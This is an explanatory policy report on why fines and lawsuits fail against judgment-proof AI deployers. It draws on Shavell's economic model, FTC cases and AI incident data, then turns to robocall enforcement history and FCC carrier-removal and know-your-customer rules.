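# Enforcing AI rules against short-lived and judgment-proof deployers

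## Why fines and lawsuits fail against companies with nothing to lose

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) work through penalties that follow harm. A regulator investigates a company and fines it, or an injured person sues and a court awards damages. The prospect of paying should make companies careful, and damages should compensate the victims.

Fines and lawsuits fail when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay what a court or regulator could order, or that it is out of reach of collection. The problem is much older than AI. Telephone fraudsters, owners of nearly exhausted oil wells and anonymous sellers on online marketplaces have all caused harm they never paid for, and much of what regulators know about the problem comes from those trades. AI makes it easier to do a lot of harm with few assets. A few people renting access to a model can run a service, or a fraud,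 that reaches thousands of strangers, with hardly any staff and hardly any premises or equipment that a court could seize.

### From the cloud to the user

An AI product usually passes through several companies before it reaches anybody. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing power. Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell access to them, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Some of those customers resell the access. The deployer is the person or firm that uses the model in a product, service or campaign, such as a legal-advice app or a batch of automated phone calls. The user is whoever operates the result, though it may harm people who never chose to use it. An upstream provider is any firm whose service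 the deployer depends on, including web hosts, payment processors and app stores.

The AI supply chain has a few firms at the top and many deployers at the bottom, and small deployers depend heavily on the firms above them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations and the links between them. It describes resources and control concentrating at the top while use and risk expand rapidly at the bottom. The search started from 36 large model providers, so it covers the top far better than the bottom, and a two-person company with no press coverage is unlikely to appear in it. Nearly all AI deployments need the big cloud companies for computing, storage and networking, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), and an application built around one model's quirks can be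 costly to move to another. The main exception to this dependence is the open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's involvement.

In the AI supply chain, money and knowledge of how a product is used tend to belong to different companies. The EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the usual reason for the split: model providers tend to have more expertise and resources, while firms further down the chain know more about what the product is for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) goes further and argues that no single actor fully understands how the whole system works. A regulator may therefore have to choose between a deployer that knows how the product is being used but has no assets, and a provider that has plenty of money but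 may not know what the customer is doing.

### Where a case breaks down

A claim against a deployer can fail because the claimant never finds out who the deployer is. A website does not have to name its operator, and a caller can fake a phone number. A deployer can also operate through a shell company, a registered company with little or no business or assets of its own, so that the claimant finds the company's name but not the people behind it.

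After identifying the defendant, the claimant still has to serve them, which means delivering the court papers in a way the law accepts. A false address or a home in an uncooperative country can delay service for months or prevent it entirely. If the defendant receives the papers and ignores them, the court can still enter a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant because the other side never answered. A default judgment is often easy to win, but it is only a right to collect, and a defendant who never came to court is unlikely to pay voluntarily.

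When a company is fined or loses a lawsuit, there may be nothing to collect. A company is a legal person separate from its owners, and under limited liability the owners can lose only what they put into it. Its creditors ordinarily cannot take the owners' houses or savings. Courts sometimes hold shareholders liable for a company's wrongs (called "piercing the corporate veil"), but this is an exception that the claimant has to argue for.

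Finally, the company may no longer exist. Its owners can dissolve it, which formally ends the company, then share out whatever remains and start again. A new company that carries on the business of one closed to escape its debts or penalties is called a phoenix company. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point to the "trust fund" doctrine, which most US states recognise and which keeps former shareholders answerable for a dissolved company's debts for a brief time, but an investigation and a lawsuit can easily take longer. Many victims never sue at all, because suing would cost more than they could hope to recover.

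### Shavell's model

All four failures leave victims without compensation. They also affect how a company behaves before anything goes wrong. The standard account of this effect is economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his example, an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 in liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. It loses everything either way, so the other $70,000 doesn't affect how careful it is.

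Put formally, let *x* be the cost of the care an injurer takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm if the accident happens, and *y* the injurer's assets. More care lowers the probability, with diminishing returns. The total cost to society is

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

and the efficient level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Now take an injurer under strict liability, the rule that whoever causes harm pays for it, careless or not. It cannot pay more than it owns, so if it is indifferent to risk it minimises a different sum:

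*x* + *p(x)* × (the smaller of *y* and *h*)

When a company's assets are worth less than the harm it could cause, each dollar it spends on precautions saves it less than it saves society, so it spends too little. Shavell proved that injurers under strict liability spend less on precautions the fewer assets they have, and spend nothing if their assets are low enough.

The shortfall also affects who enters a risky business. An activity is worth having when its benefit exceeds the cost of proper care plus the harm that remains. An injurer with few assets weighs the benefit against the cost of its care plus only the damages it could be made to pay, so it will start activities that a fully liable company would avoid. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Even a large firm can be judgment-proof if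 an accident could cause more harm than it can pay for.

### A worked example

Suppose a deployer's product has a 10% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. A precaution, such as paying staff to check the model's riskier outputs, costs $30,000 and reduces the chance to 2%. The expected harm to society falls by $80,000, from $100,000 to $20,000. This is more than the precaution costs, so a careful company would take it.

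A deployer with $50,000 in assets expects to lose $5,000 (10% of $50,000) without the precaution and $1,000 (2% of $50,000) with it. The precaution would save it $4,000 but cost $30,000, so the deployer skips it. Because the precaution lowers the chance of loss by 8 percentage points, it pays for itself only if the deployer has at least $375,000 at stake.

This assumes that victims always find the deployer and win. Suppose instead that the deployer escapes judgment 80% of the time because it has hidden its name, moved abroad or dissolved. The precaution then reduces its chance of having to pay by only 1.6 percentage points (a fifth of eight), and the stake it would need to justify the precaution rises to $1,875,000. That is more than the harm. Since ordinary damages never exceed the harm, they cannot make the precaution worthwhile for this deployer, however wealthy it is.

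| Deployer's assets | Chance of escaping judgment | Expected liability saved by the $30,000 precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or more | 0% | $80,000 | Yes |
| $375,000 | 0% | $30,000 | Breaks even |
| $50,000 | 0% | $4,000 | No |
| $1,000,000 or more | 80% | $16,000 | No |
| $50,000 | 80% | $800 | No |

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate two problems that economists long treated as one. Escaping judgment reduces expected liability by a percentage, whereas a lack of assets caps it. Punitive damages are the usual answer to escape. If four in five wrongdoers escape, a court can make the fifth pay five times the harm, which restores the full $80,000 incentive to take care for a deployer with $5 million to lose. But a deployer with $50,000 loses $50,000 whether the court orders it to pay $50,000 or $5 million, so the larger penalty gives it no more reason to take care.

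A negligence rule, under which only careless injurers pay, helps little here. Shavell found that it gives poor injurers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because proper care frees them from liability altogether. In the example, this lowers the stake needed from $375,000 to $300,000, still six times what the small deployer owns. Even that gain may disappear, because Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that in real cases a negligent defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. With that defence available, the figure returns to $375,000.

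When a precaution costs money rather than effort, paying for it leaves less for victims to collect. Shavell notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that this makes care cheaper for a company that expects to lose everything. In principle, such a company could take too much care. With $50,000 in assets, though, the effect only raises the saving from $4,000 to $4,600, well below the precaution's $30,000 cost.

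The example also shows how little liability deters companies from entering the market. A deployer that has $50,000, skips the precaution and cannot escape judgment expects to pay $5,000. It will launch any product expected to earn more than that, even though the expected harm is $100,000 and strangers bear most of it. If it can escape judgment four times in five, the threshold falls to $1,000.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that real companies behave as the theory predicts. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has an interest in concluding that insurance is needed, but other people conducted the studies, which cover other industries.

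### How many AI deployers fit the description

Direct figures on the age, size and capital of AI deployers are hard to find. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) write in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that AI legal services often come from early-stage companies with limited funds, which can serve thousands of users cheaply but might be unable to cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error. Many of these companies also put broad liability waivers in their terms of service, so a user may have no claim at all. This is plausible, but it concerns only legal services, and Amir and colleagues do not count firms or examine their accounts.

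In March 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed order against Air AI, which sold AI tools and business opportunities. The order includes an $18 million judgment but suspends most of it because the company and its operators cannot pay. The operators owe $50,000, about 0.3% of the total. PYMNTS reported in *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities* that the FTC had also sued five related companies and three owners, so suing them did not produce the full amount either.

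Two other FTC cases ended somewhat better. The FTC reported that an order against FBA Machine and its owner set a judgment of $15.7 million, partly suspended for inability to pay, but a court had already put the business under a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a defendant's property while the case goes on. *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, adds that the owner's spouse also had to surrender funds. The other case concerned sellers of online stores who, according to BankersOnline, promised to teach customers to run the stores using AI. The judgment was $21.8 million, also partly suspended, and the defendants gave up property and accounts worth millions of dollars, which the FTC will use for refunds. How much victims get back seems to depend partly on how early a court takes control of the assets.

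A fraud enforcer selected these cases, and in some of them AI may have been more of a sales pitch than a working product. They show that such companies exist and that large judgments against them can be nearly worthless, but they provide little evidence about ordinary start-ups.

Databases of AI incidents provide broader evidence, mostly about whether deployers can be identified. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,001 incidents from three public databases. Of the 3,828 that involved malicious actors and misuse, 1,706 (45%) had no named organisation that provided or deployed the system. The records rest largely on news reports, however, and an investigator with legal powers might find a name where a journalist did not. The paper also leaves out people who use AI privately, so some of the 1,706 cases may involve a lone individual and no hidden company.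 Of all 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involve no company that files with the US securities regulator, but this does not mean the companies are small, because OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok are all in this group.

In an earlier count, *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of 962 incidents from one database. Four-fifths of those cases involved deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic images, video or audio of real people. In one, an anonymous caller imitated a Canadian couple's son and asked them for legal fees. Yet in almost 45% of all the incidents, the developer and the deployer were the same organisation, usually a large technology company. Richards and colleagues warn that the database is not representative because it depends on press coverage, almost all in English, which favours surprising stories and probably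 well-known names. They also found that having an identifiable culprit was not associated with better accountability, so identifying the deployer does not guarantee redress.

On this evidence, judgment-proof deployers are a serious problem in fraud and deepfakes, and likely one among young companies with many users. Nobody has shown that AI deployers are typically judgment-proof. Plenty of recorded harm comes from firms that could pay, and for them fines and lawsuits may work about as well as they do elsewhere.

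### Four remedies

For the rest, governments have tried four approaches, in telephony, company law, oil drilling, online retail and, recently, AI. Each changes a different variable in the deployer's calculation.

The law can hold a company's owners and managers personally liable or prosecute them. Shavell thought the fear of prison could make people take care when the risk of losing their assets would not, though he also considered criminal punishment costly to society. Either approach requires knowing who these people are, especially the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company.

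The state can instead secure money in advance by requiring a company to post a bond, buy insurance or hold minimum assets before it starts work. These requirements shut out some people with little money whose activity would have done more good than harm, a problem Shavell examined in 2005.

Anyone who wants a phone line, a company or an AI model can be required to register with a verified identity. This is often done through a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires the supplier to establish who a customer is, and often what the service is for, before or while supplying it. Banks have long had such duties. By itself, registration only makes escape harder. A deployer with $50,000 that everyone can find still saves just $4,000 by taking the precaution.

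The remaining option is to make upstream providers responsible for their customers. They can act as gatekeepers, which check customers and refuse service to prevent wrongdoing, or bear fallback liability, which applies only when the deployer cannot be found or cannot pay. Shavell expected liability for a second party to reduce risk to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. The largest cloud companies and model providers have the assets, at least for harms short of a catastrophe. It is much less clear how far they can control a customer's use of a model, or how many of the customers they turn away would switch to another provider or an open-weight model.

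## Robocallers who were fined and did not pay

A robocall plays a recorded message, and a small company can place millions of them a day. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks in the United States, has twice announced the largest fine in its history against robocallers, proposing $225 million in 2020 and imposing $299,997,000 in 2023. Both fines were against people whom a court had excused, or would soon excuse, from paying smaller sums because they had no money.

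### Rising Eagle

John Spiller and Jakob Mears ran a calling business in Texas. They placed 1,047,677,198 robocalls between January 2 and May 14, 2019, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2020). The messages offered health insurance from companies such as Cigna and Blue Cross Blue Shield, but anyone who pressed 3 reached a call centre with no connection to those companies. Spiller and Mears also spoofed the calls, making a false number appear on the recipient's caller ID. Nearly 10 million calls showed numbers belonging to the insurer Genworth, and so many angry people rang back that its phone network became unusable.

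Investigators identified the callers without much trouble. The Industry Traceback Group, a body run by phone companies, traces suspicious calls back from carrier to carrier to their source. It traced these to an Ohio carrier, R Squared Telecom, which named Rising Eagle when the FCC subpoenaed its records. Spiller admitted to the group that he made millions of calls a day. He also admitted targeting people on the National Do Not Call Registry because that was good for business.

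Spiller and Mears placed the calls through Rising Eagle Capital Group LLC, which had registered two other names for itself in Texas, RPG Leads and Rising Phoenix Holdings. The men also had a company called Rising Eagle Capital Group – Cayman, controlled Only Web Leads LLC and JSquared Telecom LLC, and sometimes traded as Rising Phoenix Group. JSquared was formed four weeks into the calling campaign. The names gave the men little legal protection, since the FCC proposed to fine both of them personally along with their businesses, and made the fine final in March 2021.

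Eight states had meanwhile sued in federal court, and Spiller settled in March 2023. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment Against John C. Spiller* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, imposed a judgment of $122,339,320. Spiller had to pay $50,000, about 0.04%, within a year, and the court would then suspend the rest because he could not afford it. Mears also settled. The two judgments total $244,658,640, largely suspended for the same reason, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Shuts Down Texas Robocallers*.

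The states got a permanent ban on robocalls and telemarketing instead of the money. Spiller could still run a phone service if he screened his customers and blocked illegal calls. He also had to dissolve three of the companies, which were reportedly already defunct. If he broke the order, the states could ask the court to make the whole $122 million due.

### What Spiller did next

A year later Spiller had paid nothing, not even the $10,000 due in the first month. The states asked the court to hold him in contempt. According to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Show Cause* (2024), Spiller testified that his bank balance was about minus $249 and that his most expensive purchase in three months had been a bottle of water. His stepfather, Harold Speight, testified that Spiller owned a Ford pickup truck.

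Spiller had also stayed in the phone business. In September 2022, six months before the settlement, Spiller and Spiller's fiancée persuaded Speight to buy a small carrier called Every1 Telecom. Speight had never worked in telecoms and did not know what "Internet Protocol" meant. Spiller found about two-thirds of the customers and took 20% of the net income. By December 2023 the Traceback Group had linked Every1 Telecom to at least 104 traced calls, some from fraudsters posing as Amazon. A single traced call often comes from a campaign of hundreds of thousands or millions of calls.

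As Every1 Telecom wound down, Spiller prepared replacements. He registered VoIP4All in Alaska in July 2023, paying the fee with Every1 Telecom's company card, and ATX Telco in Texas that October. He gave his stepfather's name without permission in filings for both companies, and in one FCC filing for ATX Telco he gave the name Richard Scott, which he said he had made up. He got around the publicity from his FCC case by using the names John Caldwell and John Casanova with customers. He explained that people in the trade could look up John Spiller on Google and find the case.

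Spiller testified that he ran ATX Telco for about a week in December 2023 and had to shut it off after receiving six or seven tracebacks. Lawyers for the states were questioning him about the order he had broken, so he had reason to sound reformed, but the Traceback Group's records do show seven traces between December 5 and December 14. He later wrote to the states that working in US telecoms was pointless for him with his track record. If his account is right, tracebacks shut down a company he had opened despite a $122 million judgment.

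A court had already ordered Spiller to report his businesses, but the states needed bank, PayPal and traceback records to find them. One internet address connected much of the evidence. Spiller had used it to pay for the Alaska registration, and it also appeared in logins to Every1 Telecom's bank and traceback accounts.

The court found Spiller in contempt in October 2024, according to Communications Daily's *Federal Judge Robocaller Must Pay More Than 600000 to 8 States* (2025). Orrick's *District court grants state attorneys general $600K in attorney fees* (2025) reports that the court awarded the states $601,763 in legal fees and costs the following May. The fees and costs alone were twelve times the $50,000 Spiller had not paid.

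In the Arkansas Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Modify the Stipulated Order* (2024), the states asked for five changes to the settlement, the fifth of which was payment of the full $122 million. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Order* (2025) adopts four changes, apparently not including that payment. The new terms bar Spiller from starting any telecoms company, working with certain people who had helped him, and using aliases in government filings, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Wins Judgment Forcing Robocaller Out of Telecommunications Business* (2025). By Shavell's logic, leaving out the $122 million made little difference, because $50,000 was probably already more than Spiller owned.

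### The auto-warranty network

Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones were central figures in a much larger operation. When it announced the fine, the FCC (2023) reported that the operation had made more than five billion robocalls to over 500 million phone numbers in three months of 2021, using more than a million different caller ID numbers. The operation used the calls to sell vehicle service contracts that it passed off as car warranties. It traded under eight names: Sumco Panama, Posting Express, Tech Direct, Davis Telecom, Fugle Telecom, Geist Telecom, Mobi Telecom and Virtual Telecom.

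Both men were already under lifetime telemarketing bans. Cox had settled a case with the FTC in 2013 over similar warranty calls, made through companies in Panama and Hungary. The settlement included a $1.1 million penalty, suspended because he could not pay. It also let the FTC check on him for 20 years, even by posing as a customer, according to Commsrisk's *5 Facts about the $300mn Sumco Panama Robocall Fine*. Commsrisk, a trade site scathing about both agencies, asks why it took a new investigation to discover that he was back.

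In 2017, a California judge entered default judgments against Jones and nine companies, with a $2.7 million penalty. Commsrisk's *More Enormous Fines Proposed for Robocallers Who Never Paid Their Previous Fines* describes the penalty as unpaid and does not mention a suspension. When the FCC proposed its own fine years later, nobody from the network replied.

Most of the calls had stopped by the time the FCC imposed that fine in August 2023. In 2022 the FCC had told every US carrier to stop carrying traffic from certain members of the network, and it reported that the warranty calls then fell by 99%.

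The figure comes from the FCC and covers only this kind of call, so Cox and Jones could have moved on to selling something else. Ohio's attorney general sued members of the network at about the same time, which may have scared some of them off. If call volume before the cut-off was similar to that of 2021, the remaining 1% would still have been about half a million calls a day. Even so, two earlier penalties and two lifetime bans had not prevented five billion calls, and it is hard to see what besides the cut-off could have stopped nearly all the calls so quickly. The cut-off depended only on the carriers, so it worked without the callers' money or cooperation. Carriers have businesses to protect, and the FCC can now remove them from the phone network if they don't comply.

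### How much the government collects

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in robocall penalties and collected $6,790, or about three cents for every $1,000. Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, repeated the $6,790 figure in June 2020 when the agency proposed the Rising Eagle fine. She said it was not a good sign that the Justice Department, which has to collect these fines, had not joined the case.

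The newspaper's other two figures, $1.5 billion ordered since 2004 and $121 million collected, are the FTC's. Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two agencies. For example, *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid* (In Compliance Magazine) attributes the $1.5 billion to FCC orders and the $121 million to FTC lawsuits. Those numbers cannot describe the same penalties, because the FTC does not collect the FCC's fines, of which the government had recovered only $6,790.

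The FTC therefore collected about 8% of what it won, a low rate but thousands of times higher than the FCC's. Part of the gap may exist because the FTC won its money through lawsuits, where a judge can order payment and sometimes freeze assets early. Another part may exist because the government has years to sue over an FCC fine, so some of the $208 million could have been collected later. More recent totals are hard to find. In 2023 Rosenworcel, by then the FCC's chair, was still asking Congress to let the agency sue to collect its own fines.

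### From proposed fine to payment

The FCC proposes a fine by sending a "notice of apparent liability", which states the facts and the rules it thinks the recipient has broken. The recipient can answer in writing, and the FCC then decides whether to issue a forfeiture order, which sets the amount. The recipient can do nothing or challenge the order in a federal appeals court, which has no jury and reviews the FCC's own record of the case.

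If the recipient does nothing, the FCC can refer the case to the Justice Department. The department decides whether to sue, and it has five years from the order to do so. If it sues, it has to prove the violations to a jury as though the FCC had never found any. It can start looking for the defendant's money only after it wins. For Rising Eagle, the five years ended in March 2026, so it is too late to collect the $225 million unless the department had sued by then. For Cox and Jones, the deadline is August 2028.

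In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) settled that the recipient of a forfeiture order has no duty to pay before such a trial. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid and then argued that the process violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases. Two years earlier, in SEC v. Jarkesy, the Court had relied on that amendment to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from imposing fraud penalties in its own proceedings. The SEC could enforce those penalties immediately, for example by taking money from a person's wages.

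The Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC because the agency's orders have so much less legal effect. The FCC cannot use a forfeiture order to seize anything. The amount earns no interest, nonpayment brings no extra penalty, and the agency may not hold an unpaid order against the recipient in its other proceedings. It can still raise the underlying facts there, but the recipient can contest them again. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that a jury makes the final decision before anyone must pay, which is all the Seventh Amendment requires.

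The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with that reasoning but thought the Court should have given the companies their money back. He pointed out that the FCC's own orders had said payment "shall be made" within thirty days, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). The majority did not decide whether the companies were due a refund.

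The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to be sued. Large carriers still have reasons to pay, such as their reputation and the cost of a trial. A robocaller who already operates under a false name has little reputation to lose, and the ruling mostly confirms to him that ignoring the FCC is legally safe.

### What a company can do in the meantime

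The FCC issued the Rising Eagle order 22 months after the last call it covered. Every1 Telecom operated under Speight for about 15 months and ATX Telco carried calls for about a week, so at that pace either could have opened and closed before the FCC issued an order against it. The Justice Department could then take up to five more years to sue, and because no interest accrues, the recipient would not owe more for the delay.

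If the fine names only a company, its owners can use that time to empty and dissolve it, leaving the government with at best a short-lived claim against the former shareholders. Naming the people behind the company, as the FCC did with Spiller and Mears, prevents this, but the government still can't collect from them if they have no money. The Justice Department also has to choose which cases to pursue, and it has little reason to pursue a defendant with an overdrawn bank account.

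Letting the FCC sue on its own, as Rosenworcel wanted, would remove one cause of delay. It might also recover some money while a business is still running. In 2023, when Spiller was supposed to be paying the states $50,000, Every1 Telecom paid him about $20,000 and his fiancée nearly $30,000. Its account also paid $40,000 to a vape wholesaler, which Speight said he knew nothing about. If a court had frozen the account in time, it could have collected the $50,000, but nothing in these records suggests that it would have found millions.

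## Phone carriers made answerable for their customers

The FCC ended most of the warranty calls by ordering carriers to stop serving particular callers. Under a broader rule that now covers the whole network, a carrier may accept calls from another carrier only if that carrier is on an FCC list. The FCC can remove a carrier from the list without collecting any money from it. Carriers must also know their customers, although the FCC and the industry disagree about how much they must know.

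### Signing and tracing calls

Caller ID was easy to fake because carriers passed along whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. The TRACED Act of 2019 directed the FCC to make carriers adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for authenticating caller ID, by the end of June 2021. The carrier where a call starts signs it digitally, and the carrier that delivers the call checks the signature.

The signature carries one of three grades. An A means that the first carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer is allowed to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but not whether the customer is allowed to use the number, and a C means that it only received the call from somewhere else, often abroad. Fraudulent calls can still get a good grade, because a fraudster can rent a real number and a careless carrier can give an A to a customer it doesn't know. Signatures require Internet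 Protocol equipment, so the FCC exempts some carriers with older networks.

Traceback works without signatures. The Industry Traceback Group, which traced Rising Eagle's calls, starts with the carrier that delivered a suspicious call and asks it to check its records for the carrier that handed the call over. The group then asks each earlier carrier the same question until it reaches the carrier whose customer placed the call, the "gateway" carrier that brought the call into the country, or a carrier that does not answer. Carriers have 24 hours to reply (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

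A traceback can therefore end with a company to hold responsible even if nobody finds the caller. Carriers can also be penalized for failing to answer. In June 2026 the FCC cut off SK Teleco, which had not sufficiently answered 16 tracebacks and then did not respond to an FCC order about them.

### A filing that works as a licence

The FCC's list is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in April 2021. At first only the carriers at either end of a call had to file, but the FCC gradually extended the duty to carriers in between. Resellers that own no network have to file too. Each carrier gives its business details, certifies how far it has adopted STIR/SHAKEN and uploads a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network. The database holds more than 11,000 filings, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of FCC proposals from July.

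This reporting duty has force because a carrier may accept calls directly from another carrier only if that carrier's filing appears in the database and the FCC has not removed it. Small carriers rely on other carriers to reach most American phones, so one that loses its filing has almost nothing left to sell. It may not file again until two FCC bureaus consent.

Removal from the database works like losing a licence, but getting listed has been much less like obtaining one. The FCC has removed filings in which the carrier had uploaded an unrelated tax document instead of a plan, and one that used the personal details of someone unconnected to the company. All of these had evidently been listed first. In July the FCC proposed a rule under which a filing would not count until the agency had accepted and published it.

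Removal avoids the main weaknesses of fines because it doesn't require a jury trial and works even if the company has no money. Within two business days, the other carriers must block everything from the removed company except emergency calls.

Carriers that keep accepting calls from a firm missing from the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database risk fines of their own. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a $4.5 million penalty against Voxbeam, a carrier that had apparently passed on tens of thousands of calls from an unlisted foreign firm. A carrier in the middle of the network often has more to lose than a robocaller, but enforcement was still slow. The FCC proposed the penalty a year after Voxbeam carried the calls, over four days in spring 2025.

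The two days also cover only the last step. For most defects, the FCC first sends a notice, then issues an order giving the carrier 14 days to fix the filing or defend it, and only then removes it. For wilful violations, it can skip a step and allow 10 days. The process can take far longer. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that Belthrough received a notice about suspicious traffic in September 2025 and kept transmitting suspected illegal calls, some impersonating banks and internet companies. The FCC removed the carrier in March 2026, about six months after the notice, whereas Spiller's ATX Telco carried calls for only about a week.

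### Who the FCC has removed

In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 carriers to fix their filings or explain why they should stay on the list. It removed 185 carriers on August 6, 2025, and another 1,203 on August 25. Those two orders account for nearly all of the more than 1,400 removals since January 2025, so the total mostly reflects one enforcement effort.

The two groups may not have been equally dangerous. When the FCC (2025) announced the larger removal, it noted that all of the first 185 had appeared in at least one traceback, either as the source of a suspicious call, as its gateway or as a carrier that did not respond. The FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2025) nevertheless gives missing or incomplete mitigation plans as the legal ground for removing them. The FCC made no similar statement about tracebacks for the 1,203. Some of them may have been fraudsters and others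 small firms that had neglected a form. By March 2026 the FCC had provisionally let 35 removed carriers back in, on condition that they correct their filings.

Later removals have been smaller and more clearly based on conduct. The FCC (2026) cut off 14 carriers on September 2, 2026, for breaking its robocall rules. *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that in October the agency removed Mexico IP Phone, which had used deceptive methods. The FCC had earlier accused the company of submitting a falsified authorisation to get phone numbers directly from the national numbering administrator. On November 13 the FCC removed eight carriers that had ignored repeated traceback requests.

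It is much harder to establish whether illegal calls fell. The FCC wrote in July 2026 that its removals had been effective at getting bad carriers' filings out of the database, but that doesn't show that calls fell. The 99% fall in warranty calls happened three years before the mass removals. Independent measurements of the removals' effect on call volume are hard to find. In April 2026 the FCC still received more complaints about illegal calls than about any other subject, and in November Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* put illegal robocalls at billions a month. There might have been more without the removals, but nobody seems to have shown this.

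### How removed carriers come back

One Owl Telecom shows why removing a carrier may accomplish little. In 2023 the FCC linked the company to two others that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The three had different names but the same staff, internet addresses and customers, and illegal calls continued throughout. One Owl was in effect a phoenix company, except that its owners were escaping a blocked connection rather than a debt. The FCC could link the companies because they had so much in common, and a more careful operator would have changed the internet addresses as well as the name.

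The FCC also suspects that bad actors are adding "dummy filings" to the database under names that belong to no working carrier, so that a removed carrier can quickly start again under one of those names. The agency says it is still exploring whether this happens, and it has not said how many of the 11,000 filings might be dummies.

Other tricks are less speculative. Some foreign carriers set up a nominal American office and certify that they are domestic. Some carriers upload their plans as files that the FCC's software can't search, and the agency thinks a few do so on purpose. A carrier can also delete its own filing, which hides the filing from public view and may help the carrier avoid an enforcement case. People can also enter the business by buying an existing carrier, as Spiller's stepfather did with Every1 Telecom.

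Software could find many related filings by looking for matching addresses, phone numbers or email accounts, or for suspiciously similar plans. But honest carriers also share office buildings and consultants, and sometimes have similar names, so automatically rejecting matches would block some of them. The FCC has asked whether only the closest matches should trigger automatic rejection. It has also asked whether removed filings should stay visible with a label. They now disappear from the public database, which makes it hard for other carriers to tell whether a new customer has broken the rules before.

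### The proposals of 2026

A 2020 FCC rule requires the carrier where a call starts to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, including knowing its customers, but lets carriers choose the measures. In April 2026 the FCC proposed more specific requirements in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). Under the proposal, a carrier might have to collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and alternative phone number. Customers who place calls in bulk would also have to explain what the calls are for and give the internet address they will send them from.

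The carrier would then have to check the answers. For an ordinary customer, this could mean a copy of an identity document. For a bulk caller, it could mean incorporation records, proof of address and evidence that the business exists, such as a shop or website. Much of this comes from a 2024 settlement with the carrier Lingo Telecom. The FCC lists warning signs that should prompt a closer look, including a virtual office, a brand-new website and payment in cryptocurrency. Carriers would keep the records for four years after the customer leaves.

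The FCC proposed a base penalty of $2,500 for each illegal call, so that a fine grows with the harm. That would hold for a rich carrier, but a carrier with $100,000 in assets would lose everything after 40 calls, and by Shavell's reasoning further calls would cost it nothing extra. The case of Every1 Telecom suggests that some carriers are about as judgment-proof as the callers they serve. The threat of removal probably matters more to those carriers than the size of the fine.

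In May the FCC proposed that each carrier vet any carrier that passes calls to it directly. It would have to collect information from that carrier itself, verify the information, check the carrier's filing and compliance with FCC rules, and monitor its traffic. It would have to refuse service if it could not reasonably conclude that the other company was genuine, or if it found that the company was likely to send illegal calls. The penalty would again be $2,500 a call. This would give a solvent carrier in the middle of the network a reason to examine a suspect carrier that sends it calls, without waiting for the FCC to remove that carrier.

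The July proposals concern the people behind a carrier. The FCC asked whether it should bar owners, directors, managers and key employees of removed carriers from running or owning another one, for a fixed period or permanently. A bar could extend to consultants who knowingly submit false filings for several carriers. The agency had declined to adopt a broader ban in 2023, partly because it might hurt innocent companies connected to the same person, but said it would think again if repeat offences increased. It now reports a growing risk that removed operators return through related companies. (It also asked whether carriers should have to provide a letter of credit before filing.)

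A bar on named individuals works only if the names are real, and Spiller used false ones in his filings. The FCC has therefore also asked whether carriers should submit copies of identity documents for their owners and leaders, and the names of everyone who holds at least 10% of the company. These requirements would not stop a barred person from having a willing relative sign instead.

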